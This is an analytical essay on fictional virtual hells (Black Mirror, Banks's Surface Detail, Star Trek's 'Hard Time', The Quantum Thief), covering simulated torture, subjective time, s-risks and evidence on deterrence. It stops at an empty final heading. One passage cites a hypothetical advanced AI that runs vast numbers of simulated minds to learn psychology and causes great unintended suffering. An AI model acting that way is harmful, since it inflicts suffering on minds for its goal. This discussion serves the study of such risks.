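# Why fictional societies build virtual hells: deterrence, retribution, interrogation and entertainment

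## Virtual hells and the purposes their suffering can serve

A virtual hell is a simulated environment that someone builds, or keeps running, so that the minds inside it suffer. The idea comes from science fiction and depends on the earlier idea that a human mind could run as software. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Eschatology*, an entry on fictional afterlives, names two novels with hells of this kind. In Greg Bear's *Queen of Angels* (1990), people inflict the torments of the damned electronically, and in Iain M. Banks's *Surface Detail* (2010), some civilisations send the minds of the dead to simulated hells.

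Fictional societies build virtual hells for many reasons. Some want to frighten the living into good behaviour, or to make criminals serve long sentences quickly. Others want revenge, a confession, obedience or entertainment. The reason determines what would persuade the builders to stop.

### What makes a simulation a hell

The technology alone does not make a hell. "San Junipero", a 2016 episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*, takes place in a simulated party town where elderly and dying people can be young again and may choose to stay after death. A guest could have her heart broken there, but nobody runs the town to make guests suffer.

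A virtual prison resembles a virtual hell in that it holds a mind in a place it cannot leave, and the inmate may well be bored, homesick or angry. But a prison meant only to confine still works if the inmate becomes content, while a hell has then failed, because it is meant to cause suffering. Even an empty white room, without fire or devils, can be a hell if someone leaves a mind alone in it for long enough in order to make it suffer.

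A virtual hell can seem much like the hell of religious belief to those inside it. Denis the Carthusian, a fifteenth-century theologian, asked his readers to picture a naked man in a glowing stove who will never get out. Charles Day quoted the passage in Physics Today's *Computing hell* (2013) because it had reminded him of Banks's novel. But believers attribute hell to divine judgement on an immortal soul, whereas people build and own a virtual hell and can turn it off, so they can be asked why they keep it running. Its inmates also need not be dead. Natalie Zutter, writing in the magazine Reactor, observes that two copied minds in another *Black Mirror* episode are in hellish situations but not in any sort of afterlife. Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle joked about the resemblance in *Inferno* (1975), whose hero, a science fiction writer, spends much of the book inventing technological explanations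 for a hell that is real.

A simulation full of misery is not strictly a virtual hell if its owners were pursuing some other goal and did not care whether the minds inside suffered. Those minds might never know that nobody had wanted their suffering.

### Uploads, copies, subjective time and resets

Most of these stories depend on the upload, a mind scanned from a brain and run as software. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Upload* traces a rough form of the idea back to the 1940s. In Robert Silverberg's *To Live Again* (1969), recorded minds still had to live in other people's brains. John Varley's stories of the later 1970s appear to be the first to suggest that making several copies of one person could be easy. By Rudy Rucker's *Software* (1982), the recorded mind was explicitly a program.

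Neuroscientists who try to reproduce real brains distinguish simulation from emulation, which fiction tends not to do. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says that a simulation of a brain only has to match its outputs, while an emulation also reproduces, at some chosen level of detail, the internal causes of those outputs. It gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. The stories need emulation, because the inmate of a virtual hell has to hurt for the same reasons the original person would, rather than just imitate screaming convincingly.

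No one can emulate a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe whole-brain models of the fruit fly that reproduce known circuit behaviour, and trial simulations that approach the size of a human brain but greatly simplify its biology. No one has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, reports that the experts did not expect whole brain emulations soon and were unsure they would ever arrive, though they thought AI could bring the date forward.

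The "cookie" in the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas" (2014) fits all the machinery of a virtual hell into one small object. According to the Black Mirror Wiki's *White Christmas*, a wealthy woman named Greta has an operation at a clinic to produce a copy of her consciousness. The copy is carried on a bean-sized chip that goes into a portable device. She remembers being Greta up to the anaesthetic, and believes she is Greta until a technician called Matt tells her otherwise. Her job will be to run the real Greta's house.

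Sci-fi Interfaces' *Mind Crimes* (2017), a close study of the device's controls, lists what Matt can do to her from a tablet. He can mute her, change how fast time passes for her, and give her a simulated body in a featureless white room with a control console.

A copy is a duplicate of a mind that runs while the original or other duplicates also exist. Nothing Matt does to Greta's copy affects the real Greta, who paid for it. The two share a past but begin to diverge from the moment of copying, and Sci-fi Interfaces doubts that the copy would know the real Greta's tastes for long. The site also considers whether the copy is only acting distressed, like the artificial assistant in the comedy *The Good Place* who begs for her life purely as a safeguard against accidental rebooting. It sets this possibility aside because the episode presents Greta's copy as a complete mind that can suffer.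 Philosophers dispute whether a real upload would feel anything, but in these stories it is a premise that uploads do.

Subjective time is time as the simulated mind experiences it. A program that runs a thousand times faster than the brain it came from experiences nearly seventeen minutes for every second on the clock. Greta's copy spends three weeks alone in the white room, and then six months, while Matt waits a few seconds. This is different from being deceived about how much time has passed. In Gerald Kersh's "A Lucky Day for the Boar" (1962), one of the stories in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Time Distortion*, trickery persuades a prisoner that a brief stay in jail has lasted for decades.

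In the episode, a second cookie experiences five years in 70 minutes, roughly 37,600 times normal speed. A police officer later sets the same cookie to 1,000 years a minute, or about 526 million times normal speed. At that rate, the Black Mirror Wiki calculates, one day outside would last 1,440,000 years inside.

The last mechanism is the reset, which returns part of a simulation to an earlier state. When the mind in that second cookie smashes a radio, another appears in its place, playing louder. Resetting the surroundings keeps a torment from wearing out. Resetting the mind as well would let the operator undo death, madness or habituation and start again, removing the limits that a living body puts on torture. The makers of the cookie seem unable to reset a mind, since Matt has to break his copies "without letting them snap completely", and his company sells the ones that do snap to the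 games industry.

### Suffering as an end, a means or a side effect

People who cause suffering may want it for itself, may use it to get something else, or may simply put up with it.

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) has the best-known statement of the first attitude: "The object of torture is torture." The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Torture* takes the line to mean that oppressors inflict pain because they can, with no further use in view. (One could quibble. If the pain is there to demonstrate power, it has a use after all.)

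Matt has the second attitude. *S-risks*, a 2017 talk by Max Daniel for the Center on Long-Term Risk, opens with Matt as an example. The Center is a research group that studies how the future could come to contain vast amounts of suffering. Daniel's point was that Matt does not value the copy's suffering in itself, but uses solitary confinement to make her obey.

The third attitude is the easiest to overlook because it may involve no cruelty. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) describes the people responsible for this sort of suffering as either indifferent to it or in favour of a suffering-free alternative in theory but unwilling to make the sacrifices it would require in practice.

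Two questions help to tell the three apart: whether the builder would accept a painless substitute that did the same job, and whether they would keep the hell running if it did no job.

In an invented case, a warehouse firm copies its best night watchman and sets the copy to watch the security cameras from a simulated cellar. Whenever the copy misses something on a screen, his hand burns. When an engineer offers a version who stays just as alert without the burning, the firm accepts. It would also have switched the cellar off on the day the warehouse closed. The firm used the burning only to keep the copy alert, which was all it cared about.

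Suppose instead that the copy isn't burned, but is wretched because he is alone every night and nobody thought to give him company. The firm would still accept a contented watchman at no extra cost, and it would still switch the cellar off when the warehouse closed. But while removing the burning might let the copy fall asleep, so that the engineer would need another way to keep him awake, ending the loneliness wouldn't affect his watching at all. The loneliness is therefore a side effect, and the lower the price at which the firm refuses to fix it, the less the firm minds it.

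Finally, suppose the owner of the firm discovers that the watchman once stole from him. The owner now wants the suffering for its own sake, so he rejects the painless version and keeps paying for the electricity to run the cellar after the warehouse has closed.

Real answers would be messier than these, because someone might refuse a substitute only because of its price. Sci-fi Interfaces emphasizes that ordinary software could already have handled Greta's toast and heating, and that the cookie's makers had evidently removed the need for sleep but not the need for stimulation. The site calls this deliberate cruelty. It may be, but a mind that needed no stimulation would not fear an empty room, and Matt would have nothing to threaten her with. Keeping that need therefore fits suffering as a means at least as well as suffering as an end.

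A virtual hell may keep running only because everyone has forgotten about it, so the fact that it is still running doesn't show that its owner wants it to. A better sign is whether the owner would object if somebody else turned it off.

### Changing motives and stated motives

The warehouse owner built his cellar for one reason and kept it for another. In "White Christmas", the police likewise copy a murder suspect to get a confession, then leave the copy running once they have one. It therefore helps to ask separately why a hell was built and why it is kept running, since different people may be responsible for each. A guard, a voter and a shareholder could each want the same hell to continue for a reason its designer never considered.

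A society's stated reason for running a hell may not be its real one. Some species in *Surface Detail* defend their hells as an effective way to discourage bad behaviour, as Day notes in Physics Today. Whether they act for that reason depends on whether they would keep the hells if they discouraged nobody, or if something painless worked just as well.

The cookie's makers avoid giving a reason. Their tablet labels months of solitary confinement "time adjustment" and shows Matt a cartoon sun and moon passing over a little house while the copy endures the confinement. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction mentions a real euphemism of this sort, "extraordinary rendition", which has masked the use of torture by democracies. The cookie's customers, as Sci-fi Interfaces reconstructs their thinking, tell themselves that "it's just code". That excuse may ease Greta's conscience, but her motive for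 wanting a copy was to have her toast done properly.

### S-risks

Some researchers worry about suffering far beyond anything in a single egg-shaped gadget. They call this danger an s-risk, short for suffering risk. Daniel defined it as the risk of an outcome that would spread intense suffering across the cosmos, far more than Earth has seen in its history. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses the phrase "cosmically significant amounts" instead. Daniel's talk also used that phrase, and explained it as significant relative to the suffering one should expect in the future.

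Baumann does not count animal farming as an s-risk that has come true, even though farmers and slaughterhouses were killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. To qualify, he writes, suffering would have to exceed its current level by several orders of magnitude.

As Daniel told his audience, Greta's story is not an s-risk, and he asked them to imagine her confinement repeated across a very large population of uploads. Subjective time makes this less far-fetched than it sounds. At the police officer's setting, fewer than six thousand cookies running for one day would together experience as many years as everyone now alive lives through in a year. That would still be well short of an s-risk, and the comparison assumes that the total is what counts. In *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, a review of Baumann's later book, Rozas (2023) finds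 it problematic to define s-risks by total suffering.

Baumann sorts s-risks into three classes by how they would come about. An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way of reaching a goal causes great suffering that nobody intended. One of his examples is an advanced AI system that runs huge numbers of simulated minds to learn about human psychology. An agential s-risk arises when an agent actively wants to do harm, as a sadist might with far more powerful technology than exists today. These two classes differ in whether anyone intends harm, so suffering used as a means can belong to either class.

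A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. Wild animals on Earth already endure hunger, disease and predation, and animals on many other planets might too. If people brought wildlife to other planets while making them habitable, Baumann would class the resulting suffering as an incidental s-risk.

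## Deterrence: hells kept to make the living behave

Deterrence means preventing acts by making people expect punishment for them. A hell kept for this purpose torments the dead to influence the living, who may never see inside it. Much of Banks's *Surface Detail* concerns hells of this kind, and the novel includes a speech by one of their defenders.

### Why the novel's civilisations build hells

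*Surface Detail* is one of Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich and mostly contented civilisation of humans and intelligent machines that shares the galaxy with many others. Many advanced species in the book keep their dead running as uploads, in heavens as well as hells. Gizmodo's *In Iain M. Banks' Surface Detail, a real war over virtual Hells* describes societies, including the Culture, that run virtual heavens for people who have had enough of the physical world.

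The hells in Banks's *Surface Detail* take their design from religion. According to Hibbert's (2012) review of the novel, most species start with a creation myth, and many have the idea of a soul. By the time they acquire virtual reality and learn to copy minds, it seems obvious that a virtual afterlife should look like the one in their traditions. Banks also writes of the hells, "Some faiths insisted on them" (quoted in SciFiBloggers' *Surface Detail*).

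Banks reached the idea by a similar route. In his earlier novel *Look to Windward*, he invented a species that built itself a working Valhalla. He told Conyers (2011), in *In conversation with David Conyers*, that the more he thought about it, the more he expected most societies to do something similar. In an interview republished as GamesRadar+'s *From The Archives*, he said that anyone who starts picturing heaven soon starts thinking about hell, and that "some buggers" might actually build one.

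A society that builds a hell to make its scripture come true does not need the hell to deter anybody, because the scripture would come true even if the crime rate stayed the same. A painless hell would not fulfil it, though, because the lake of fire in the scripture hurts people. The pain is therefore part of what the builders want, even if they take no pleasure in it.

Other civilisations find the hells abhorrent. Norman's *The Culture of 'The Culture'* quotes the novel's statement that the Culture "took a particularly dim view of torture". To avoid a real war, the hells' supporters and opponents have agreed to fight a simulated one and accept the result. By the time of the novel, this War in Heaven has gone on for decades and the anti-hell side is losing. The Culture stays out of the fighting despite its disapproval of the hells. Some anti-hell officers try to hack the war. When that fails,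 they plot to destroy the real computers that run the hells, most of which belong to a businessman with contracts to host them.

A war can settle which side gets its way, but not whether hells reduce crime. The galaxy has thousands of species, some with hells and some without, so people could have learned a good deal about deterrence by comparing their crime rates.

### The Pavulean Hell

The deterrence argument comes from the Pavuleans, an elephant-like species with two trunks. Abigail Nussbaum, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, observes that they do not seem to know about the Culture and have no part in the war. They are arguing among themselves about their own Hell. Its operators build it partly out of its inmates. Norman describes roofs tiled with fingernails whose former owners still feel the pain.

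In *Surface Detail*, the authorities show Pavuleans a virtual Hell to scare them into behaving, and temporary visitors leave through a portal, according to a review by Allbery (2026). Yet Gizmodo reports that the politicians deny that Hell exists. Prin and Chay, a couple who are both academics, break in while still alive to prove that it is real. They hope to escape through the visitors' portal.

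Prin escapes without Chay and tells the Pavulean parliament what he saw. Ian Sales describes his reception in *The devil is in the surface detail* (It Doesn't Have To Be Right…). Some people in government do not believe the Hell exists, while others know it does, consider it necessary and try to discredit or silence him. One of its defenders, whom Sales calls a senator and the novel calls a Representative, tells Prin that without the prospect of punishment after death, Pavuleans would be "behaving like mere beasts in this existence". The Hell is there "as a threat, to keep people in line while they're still alive".

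If the Pavulean hell is meant to deter, the denials that it exists are hard to understand, because every Pavulean who believes them has one less reason to behave. The denials may be aimed at campaigners like Prin, since a hell that is only rumoured is harder to abolish than one that is publicly acknowledged.

The campaign against Prin is even odder, because an academic who had been to Hell and could describe it in detail was the best publicity his opponents could have had if they wanted only to frighten people. They must have feared something besides crime, presumably that Pavuleans who learned what went on in Hell would want to close it.

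Chay's treatment also fits badly with deterrence. Left behind in Hell, she becomes convinced that the world outside was never real, and without hope to lose she is no longer a satisfactory victim. Nussbaum and Hibbert both describe the solution, which is to restore enough hope to make her suffer again. It is hard to see how this would frighten anyone outside, since a deterrent only has to look terrible and the Pavulean Hell already did. Somebody in charge seems to have wanted Chay to suffer whether or not anyone was watching. The Representative may not know this and may believe his own speech.

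### The argument for a deterrent hell

The speech is short and leaves out several steps. Filled in, the argument has to go something like this:

1. Some people will do serious harm unless they expect to suffer for it.
2. Police and courts miss too many of them.
3. The prospect of suffering after death would restrain a good number of the people whom the courts miss.
4. People will expect that suffering only if a hell really exists.
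5. No milder punishment would restrain as many.
6. The harm that the hell prevents is worse than the suffering inside it.

*Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates* (Shariff and Rhemtulla, 2012) summarises a theory, held by psychologists who study religion, about why people who do not fear the police would fear punishment after death. Under this theory, a god who sees everything and fears nobody avoids the problems of human punishers, who cannot watch everyone, sometimes misjudge, and risk retaliation.

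The operators of a virtual hell would have most of the limits of human courts. They could punish a murderer who died before his trial, but they would still need to find out that he was a murderer. The Pavulean operators hold Chay, who committed no offence except entering their hell to observe it.

An eternal hell is hard to justify by comparing the harm it causes with the harm it prevents. The victims of a crime suffer for a limited time, so one inmate tormented forever will eventually have suffered more than all of them together. The argument works better for a hell with fixed terms, or for one that frightens people so well that hardly anybody ends up in it.

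### Probability and severity

Economists and criminologists often start from a simple condition. A threat deters someone when

p × S > G

Here p is the person's estimate of the probability of punishment, S is how bad they think the punishment would be, and G is what they would gain from the act. Strictly, p should be only the probability that the act adds, because someone who expects to go to hell anyway risks no extra punishment by stealing.

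A bookkeeper who could steal from her employer with no risk from the police might value the money at 50 points. Her government sends dead thieves to a virtual hell for a year, which she would count as a loss of 1,000 points. But she thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the hell exists and, if it does, a one in ten chance that its operators will connect her with the missing money. That makes p 0.01 and the expected punishment 10 points, so she steals.

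Suppose the government doubles the sentence. If she thinks two years would be twice as bad as one, the expected punishment rises to 20 points and she still steals. The sentence would have to exceed five years to deter her. If the government instead keeps the sentence at one year and convinces her that the hell is real, p rises to 0.1, the expected punishment rises to 100 points, and she doesn't steal the money.

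The formula gives probability and severity equal weight, because doubling either one doubles the result. Many people have believed in an eternal hell and sinned anyway, which suggests that people don't multiply like this. If they did, an eternal hell would deter everybody who thought there was any chance it was real.

One explanation is that dread levels off as the sentence gets longer. Suppose each extra year adds half as much dread for the bookkeeper as the year before: 1,000 points for the first, 500 for the second, 250 for the third. The total never passes 2,000 points. With p at 0.01, the threat of eternity counts for only 20 points with her, and she steals. A longer sentence could even weaken the deterrent if it made the threat less believable. A colleague who is certain that there is no hell has a p of zero, so no punishment, however bad, would deter him.

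Research on ordinary punishment also favours certainty over severity. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of the deterrence literature found far more consistent evidence that certainty deters than that severity does. He noted that almost all the evidence on certainty concerns the chance that the police will catch an offender. He concluded that lengthening already long prison sentences deters too little crime to justify the cost. A 2017 review by the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary similarly found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to job prospects, and much less that it responds to the severity of sentences.

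Nobody has measured how people respond to a credible threat of being burned for a thousand years, and it might well deter them more than the threat of a few extra years in prison. But a hell for the dead punishes people long after the crime, perhaps decades later, and their neighbours never see them arrested.

The Pavulean visits resemble the American programmes known as Scared Straight, in which teenagers who had been in trouble, or seemed likely to be, toured prisons where inmates tried to frighten them. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed nine randomised trials of such programmes and concluded that they did more harm than doing nothing, because the teenagers who took part were more likely to offend afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because those teenagers already knew that prisons existed, whereas a tour of hell might convince a doubtful visitor that hell existed.

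### Belief in hell and national crime rates

Researchers can test whether the fear of hell restrains anyone by studying people who believe in it. Shariff and Rhemtulla used surveys conducted between 1981 and 2007, in which 143,197 people in 67 countries said whether they believed in heaven and in hell. They compared the answers with United Nations figures for ten crimes, from homicide to car theft.

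Their results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely countries differ. Among countries with the same level of belief in heaven, those where belief in hell was one standard deviation higher had crime rates 1.94 standard deviations lower on average. Belief in heaven had almost exactly the opposite association, with crime rates 1.96 standard deviations higher. The pattern appeared for every crime except kidnapping and human trafficking. It also held, though slightly more weakly, for the average of all ten crimes when the researchers controlled for 13 other factors, including national income, inequality, imprisonment and attendance at religious services.

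These very large coefficients are easy to misread because countries where many people believe in hell are nearly always countries where many people believe in heaven. Coefficients this large, with opposite signs, are possible only if the correlation between the two beliefs is at least 0.87. The published figures also imply that the correlation between crime and belief in hell alone is between −0.24 and about zero, so belief in hell by itself accounts for at most about 6 percent of the variation in crime.

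The more belief in heaven exceeded belief in hell, the higher the crime rate tended to be, and this gap accounted for 54 percent of the variation in crime rates. Taken literally, this suggests that a government could reduce crime as much by closing its heavens as by opening a hell.

Shariff and Rhemtulla stress that their findings are correlations, and that something else could be responsible for both the religious beliefs and the crime rates. They also warn that, because they ran many tests without correcting for the number, readers should trust only the results that pass a stricter threshold. Once they control for other factors, the results for assault, rape, theft and drug crime pass it, but the result for homicide does not. This weakens the case, because countries record homicide more reliably than most crimes. Figures for rape and assault depend heavily on victims' willingness to go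 to the police, which may vary with religion.

The researchers thought a causal explanation plausible partly because of laboratory experiments. In one, Christian participants spent ten minutes writing about a forgiving God, a punishing God, a forgiving or punishing human being, or something neutral. They then had a chance to overpay themselves for solving anagrams. Those who had written about a forgiving God took nearly two dollars too much on average, and the others less than 50 cents, which suggests that expecting forgiveness encourages theft. Those who had written about a punishing God took no less than those who had written about something neutral, but hardly anyone in either group stole, so the experiment could not show whether fear prevents theft.

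Shariff and Rhemtulla also cite an experiment that found that reminders of God made people more generous to strangers. Gomes and McCullough repeated it in 2015, publishing their plan in advance, and found no such effect. Fear of hell may well restrain some people, but the evidence does not come close to showing that a society needs it.

### An empty hell that everyone believes in

Even if the fear works, the Representative still has to explain why the Hell must be real. In the condition p × S > G, p and S are what people believe about the likelihood and severity of punishment, whether or not the hell exists. A hoax that everyone believed would therefore deter as well as a real hell, which has no deterrent effect unless people have heard of it. The Representative's reasons support at most his claim that Pavuleans need a threat.

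People can believe in hell without anyone building one or showing it to them. SciFiBloggers cites a 2009 Harris Poll of 2,303 American adults in which 61 percent said they believed in hell. Belief averaged 91 percent in the predominantly Muslim countries of Asia that Shariff and Rhemtulla studied.

A defender of the Hell could reply that a species able to simulate minds would be harder to convince. Hibbert notes that the novel's advanced civilisations mostly outgrow belief in souls. Where priests no longer persuade anyone, a government may need witnesses, and the Pavulean visits could be an attempt to produce them.

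A visit to a virtual hell doesn't prove that anyone is suffering there, because puppets programmed to scream would look just like minds in pain. A suspicious visitor might find her dead uncle and ask him something that only he would know. A puppet would probably get it wrong, like a language model that knows someone only from a diary. But the government could pass this test by waking a real copy of the uncle for ten minutes and asking him to pretend to suffer.

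The risk of leaks is a better reason to prefer a real hell to a hoax. A hoax needs engineers and guides who know the truth. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that one of them talks, the chance that the secret gets out within fifty years is about 64 percent. After that, nobody will be afraid, and the government will have trouble persuading people of anything similar again. The operators of a real hell do not have this worry, because a witness who talks confirms the threat, as Prin does when he escapes and tells everyone what he saw.

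Even the need to have something genuine for intruders and visitors to find would justify only a very small hell. A few inmates would do, and the operators could switch them off when nobody was there to see them. But the Pavulean operators go on tormenting Chay long after Prin has left.

Even an empty hell would do harm, because the living would still fear it. *The Emotional Toll of Hell*, a 2014 study that used cross-country comparisons and experiments, reports that belief in hell reduces well-being. Still, a government that could frighten people with an empty hell would need some reason other than deterrence to fill it.

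### Whether Banks rigged the debate

Sales complains that the moral argument in *Surface Detail* is "fixed". Readers see the horror of the Hell through Prin's eyes, and the only defence they hear is what Sales calls "empty blustering". He suggests that Banks was either mocking how the political right justified invading Iraq or showing that no argument for something so repugnant is acceptable.

Other reviewers wanted a better defender of the hells too. SciFiBloggers finds the Representative's speech a cliché and wanted a character to argue, as some theologians do, that a sin against an infinitely holy God deserves an infinite penalty. Nussbaum objects that Banks never says who goes to the hells or what they did. The only inmates readers meet are blameless or pitiable.

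"I think hell is a sick idea!" Banks told Parsons (2010) in *Sci-Fi Writer Iain Banks Talks Surface Detail's Hell, Creationist Heresy*. He explained to Conyers that torture had been on his mind since it became clear that people were carrying it out in the West's name after 9/11. Given those views, he had no duty to argue for hell better than its defenders do. Real people also hold the position he gave the Representative. The book came out around the time that American evangelicals were arguing about the doctrine of hell, and Nussbaum, who does not admire the Representative's reasoning, found it very similar to what hell's defenders were saying.

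Banks also treated his own side less kindly than "fixed" suggests. Sales himself points out that the anti-hell side is losing under rules it accepted and responds by breaking its word. In the GamesRadar+ interview, Banks said he did not accept that people ever have to do bad things to achieve good ones. His example was the men who ran the gulags, many of whom thought at first that a better society justified a few people's suffering. The Representative reasons the same way, as do the anti-hell officers who are prepared to start a real war to end the hells.

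Sales is right about the speech itself. The Representative could have told Prin that a hoax would leak sooner or later, or produced figures showing that murders had fallen since the visits began. Prin would then have had to weigh the inmates' suffering against the lives the Hell had saved. Instead, the pro-Hell politicians offer to let Chay out if he joins their side.

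## Criminal sentencing: long terms served in a short time

A court usually expects to release its prisoners, unlike the operators of a hell for the dead, and it has a budget and a duty to protect the public. When fictional courts sentence people to simulated punishment, officials therefore talk more about the cost of prisons than about sin.

*The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes legal punishment as harsh or burdensome treatment that a state inflicts intentionally. Even a contented prisoner bears the burden of losing her freedom.

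### What a court could want from a simulation

If a prisoner can serve twenty years in an afternoon, the state saves money because it has to house him only for that afternoon. A pleasant simulation would be just as quick, so the savings do not require suffering. Cancelling the sentence would be cheaper still, so cost can explain why a court prefers one punishment to another but not why it punishes at all.

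Secure confinement doesn't require suffering either. A court could keep a violent man in a comfortable simulated village with no real wall to climb over, but it would have to keep him there for as long as he was dangerous, measured in time outside the simulation. If he serves twenty simulated years in one afternoon, the court gets the savings of a very short sentence, but his neighbours are protected only for that afternoon. Most people also commit fewer crimes as they get older, so an ordinary prison tends to release a less dangerous man than it took in, whereas a man leaves the fast simulation with the same young body.

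Reform takes time, which a simulation could provide. In less than a day of real time, a young burglar could learn a trade and spend years in therapy. Some of this would be painful, because it would involve remorse, but reforming him would not require starving him.

Terms longer than a human life are harder to find a use for, since no prisoner needs 300 years to learn a trade. They make sense mainly to people who want to frighten other criminals, or who hold the retributivist view that a criminal deserves to suffer for that long.

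### "Hard Time"

In "Hard Time", a 1996 episode of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, an alien people called the Argrathi convict Miles O'Brien, a visiting engineer, of espionage after he asks too many questions about their technology. He serves twenty years in a cell, then wakes strapped to a bed and learns that only a few hours have passed, according to Tracy Hemenover's *Episode Synopsis*. Rinn, an Argrathi officer, explains that her people give offenders memories of prison tailored to their personalities. She calls this "more efficient, and much more effective than maintaining an extensive prison system".

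The Argrathi call the procedure "correction". In the simulated cell, the guards sometimes leave O'Brien without food for weeks. His cellmate, Ee'char, greets him with "Welcome to hell" and teaches him to stay sane by drawing patterns in the sand. Near the end of his sentence, when both men are starving, O'Brien catches Ee'char with hidden food and kills him. He then finds that Ee'char had divided the food into two equal portions, and the next day the guards start feeding O'Brien again.

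The Argrathi punished O'Brien for asking some tactless questions, and the punishment makes him dangerous. Back home, he sleeps on the floor, threatens a barman and almost hits his small daughter. He decides that his family would be safer without him and is about to shoot himself when the station's doctor, Julian Bashir, talks him out of it. Bashir cannot remove O'Brien's memories of the sentence without wiping all his other memories.

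In Reactor's *Star Trek* (2014), a review of the episode, Keith DeCandido says the system makes perfect sense for a society that has the technology and has given up on using prison for anything except punishment. That seems right, and it means Rinn's word "effective" tells us little. If the Argrathi had wanted only to stop O'Brien from spying, they could have expelled him. Some of DeCandido's readers suspected the Argrathi had planned the killing, because the food comes back so conveniently afterwards. The episode never confirms this, but if they were right, the Argrathi designed the sentence to make the prisoner hate himself, not just to save money on prisons.

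The episode is also unclear about how much suffering took place. Rinn speaks of giving offenders memories, and if the Argrathi only planted memories, most of O'Brien's suffering began when he woke up. But Bashir discovers that they ran him through a time-compressed simulation. In that case he lived through twenty years of hunger and confinement, at nearly 88,000 times normal speed if the process took two hours. His later misery is the same either way. When a colleague tells him that none of it was real, he answers, "It's real to me." Britt (2026), in *30 Years Ago, Star Trek Went Full Black Mirror*, observes that learning it was all a dream makes matters worse for O'Brien.

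### "The Sentence"

Less than four months later, the American anthology series *The Outer Limits* broadcast an episode in which the inventor of the same kind of device is still trying to sell it. According to Apple TV's *The Sentence*, Dr Jack Henson has built a virtual prison in which convicts serve a life sentence in a few hours, and he wants the government to adopt it nationwide. He promises that it will cut costs and that nobody who serves time in it will reoffend.

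Criminologists call that second promise specific deterrence, meaning that punishment frightens the person who receives it rather than everyone else. Specific deterrence depends on what the convict remembers, so if Henson could plant a convincing memory of the ordeal, as Rinn says the Argrathi do, the convict would not have to live through it. Research on ordinary prisons gives Henson little support. In 2021 Damon Petrich and colleagues combined 116 studies and found that sending people to prison, compared with punishments such as probation, either made no difference to reoffending or slightly increased it. Prison can do better when it offers help as well as hardship. In a 2020 study of Norway, Manudeep Bhuller and colleagues found that imprisonment substantially reduced reoffending, mainly among people who had been out of work beforehand and who then joined programmes that helped them find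 jobs.

Henson's demonstration goes wrong when his team connects an innocent man to the machine. Henson has to enter it himself to save the man's life.

Wrongful convictions are a particular problem for fast sentences. An ordinary prison works slowly, which gives lawyers time to find mistakes. If an alibi turns up two years into a twenty-year sentence, the prisoner is spared the other eighteen. On Henson's machine, by the time an alibi turns up the next morning, the prisoner has already served a lifetime. O'Brien has the same problem, because the Argrathi tell his commanders about the conviction only after he has served the sentence. A careful court could wait until the convict had no appeals left, but holding him in the meantime would use up much of the money the machine was meant to save.

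Henson's case to the government was about reoffending and budgets, but the writer, Melissa Rosenberg, apparently thought he had other reasons too. The closing narration, as transcribed in Headhunter's Holosuite Wiki's *The Sentence*, is about how easily a man can "cry out for retribution" until he suffers the penalty himself.

### The Dilemma Prison

Hannu Rajaniemi's *The Quantum Thief* (2010) describes a prison meant to reform its inmates. Immortal minds called Archons run the prisons for the Sobornost, a collective of uploads that rules the inner solar system. The Archons are obsessed with game theory, the mathematics of rational decisions. The narrator, the thief Jean le Flambeur, stands naked in a glass cell with a gun and faces the prisoner in the next cell, who also has one. Each must decide whether to shoot. One neighbour, an artificial soldier called a warmind, has shot him fourteen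 thousand times.

The game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two prisoners who both hold their fire get 3 points each, and two who both shoot get 1 each. If only one shoots, the shooter gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Shooting always scores higher, since it earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other prisoner holds fire, and 1 instead of 0 if the other shoots. Two rational strangers who meet once will therefore shoot each other and get 1 point each, though both would have got 3 by holding their fire.

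Repeating the game gives the prisoners a reason to cooperate. The warmind plays tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates in the first game and then copies its opponent's previous move. Over ten games against it, a prisoner who always cooperates scores 30 points, while one who always shoots scores only 14. But a prisoner who cooperates nine times and shoots in the last game scores 32. Le Flambeur knows how many games remain in each round, so he knows when he can shoot without retaliation.

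At the end of a round, a prisoner who has outscored his neighbours wins copies of himself, which replace and erase the losers. In a block of cooperators, each prisoner with four neighbours earns 12 points per turn, compared with 4 in a block of shooters, so the cooperative blocks should spread in the long run. The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May found a similar result in 1992, when cooperators in their grid simulation survived among defectors by forming clusters. In the novel, the system has a flaw called the All-Defector, which looks to every prisoner like himself. It can win his trust, shoot him and take the 5 points.

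Even without the All-Defector, the Archons would have trouble showing that they had reformed anybody. Their prison could become more cooperative without any prisoner changing, because they erase the uncooperative prisoners and duplicate the rest. The Archons also alter each mind slightly whenever they revive it, and claim that this will eventually turn any prisoner into a "rehabilitated cooperator". Le Flambeur has mostly learned to look like one. He tries to fool the warmind with false memories of cooperation. After a warrior named Mieli breaks him out to steal something for her employer, he tells her that he is now too virtuous to steal. He finds that he retains "some selfish impulses after all" when she offers to throw him out and fetch another copy.

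Gwern.net's *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy* makes the prison look more useful. On its reading of the later novels, le Flambeur arranged his own imprisonment because it was the only place he might become a kinder man. His sentence would then have been closer to a treatment he chose than to a punishment.

The Archons make sure that prisoners feel every bullet, and le Flambeur calls the place a "virtual hell". The pain probably does little, because the scores decide which prisoners survive and would do so even if being shot felt like nothing. The Archons can also teach with pleasure. When le Flambeur earns points for cooperating, he feels a warmth like whisky.

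### Roache's thousand-year sentence

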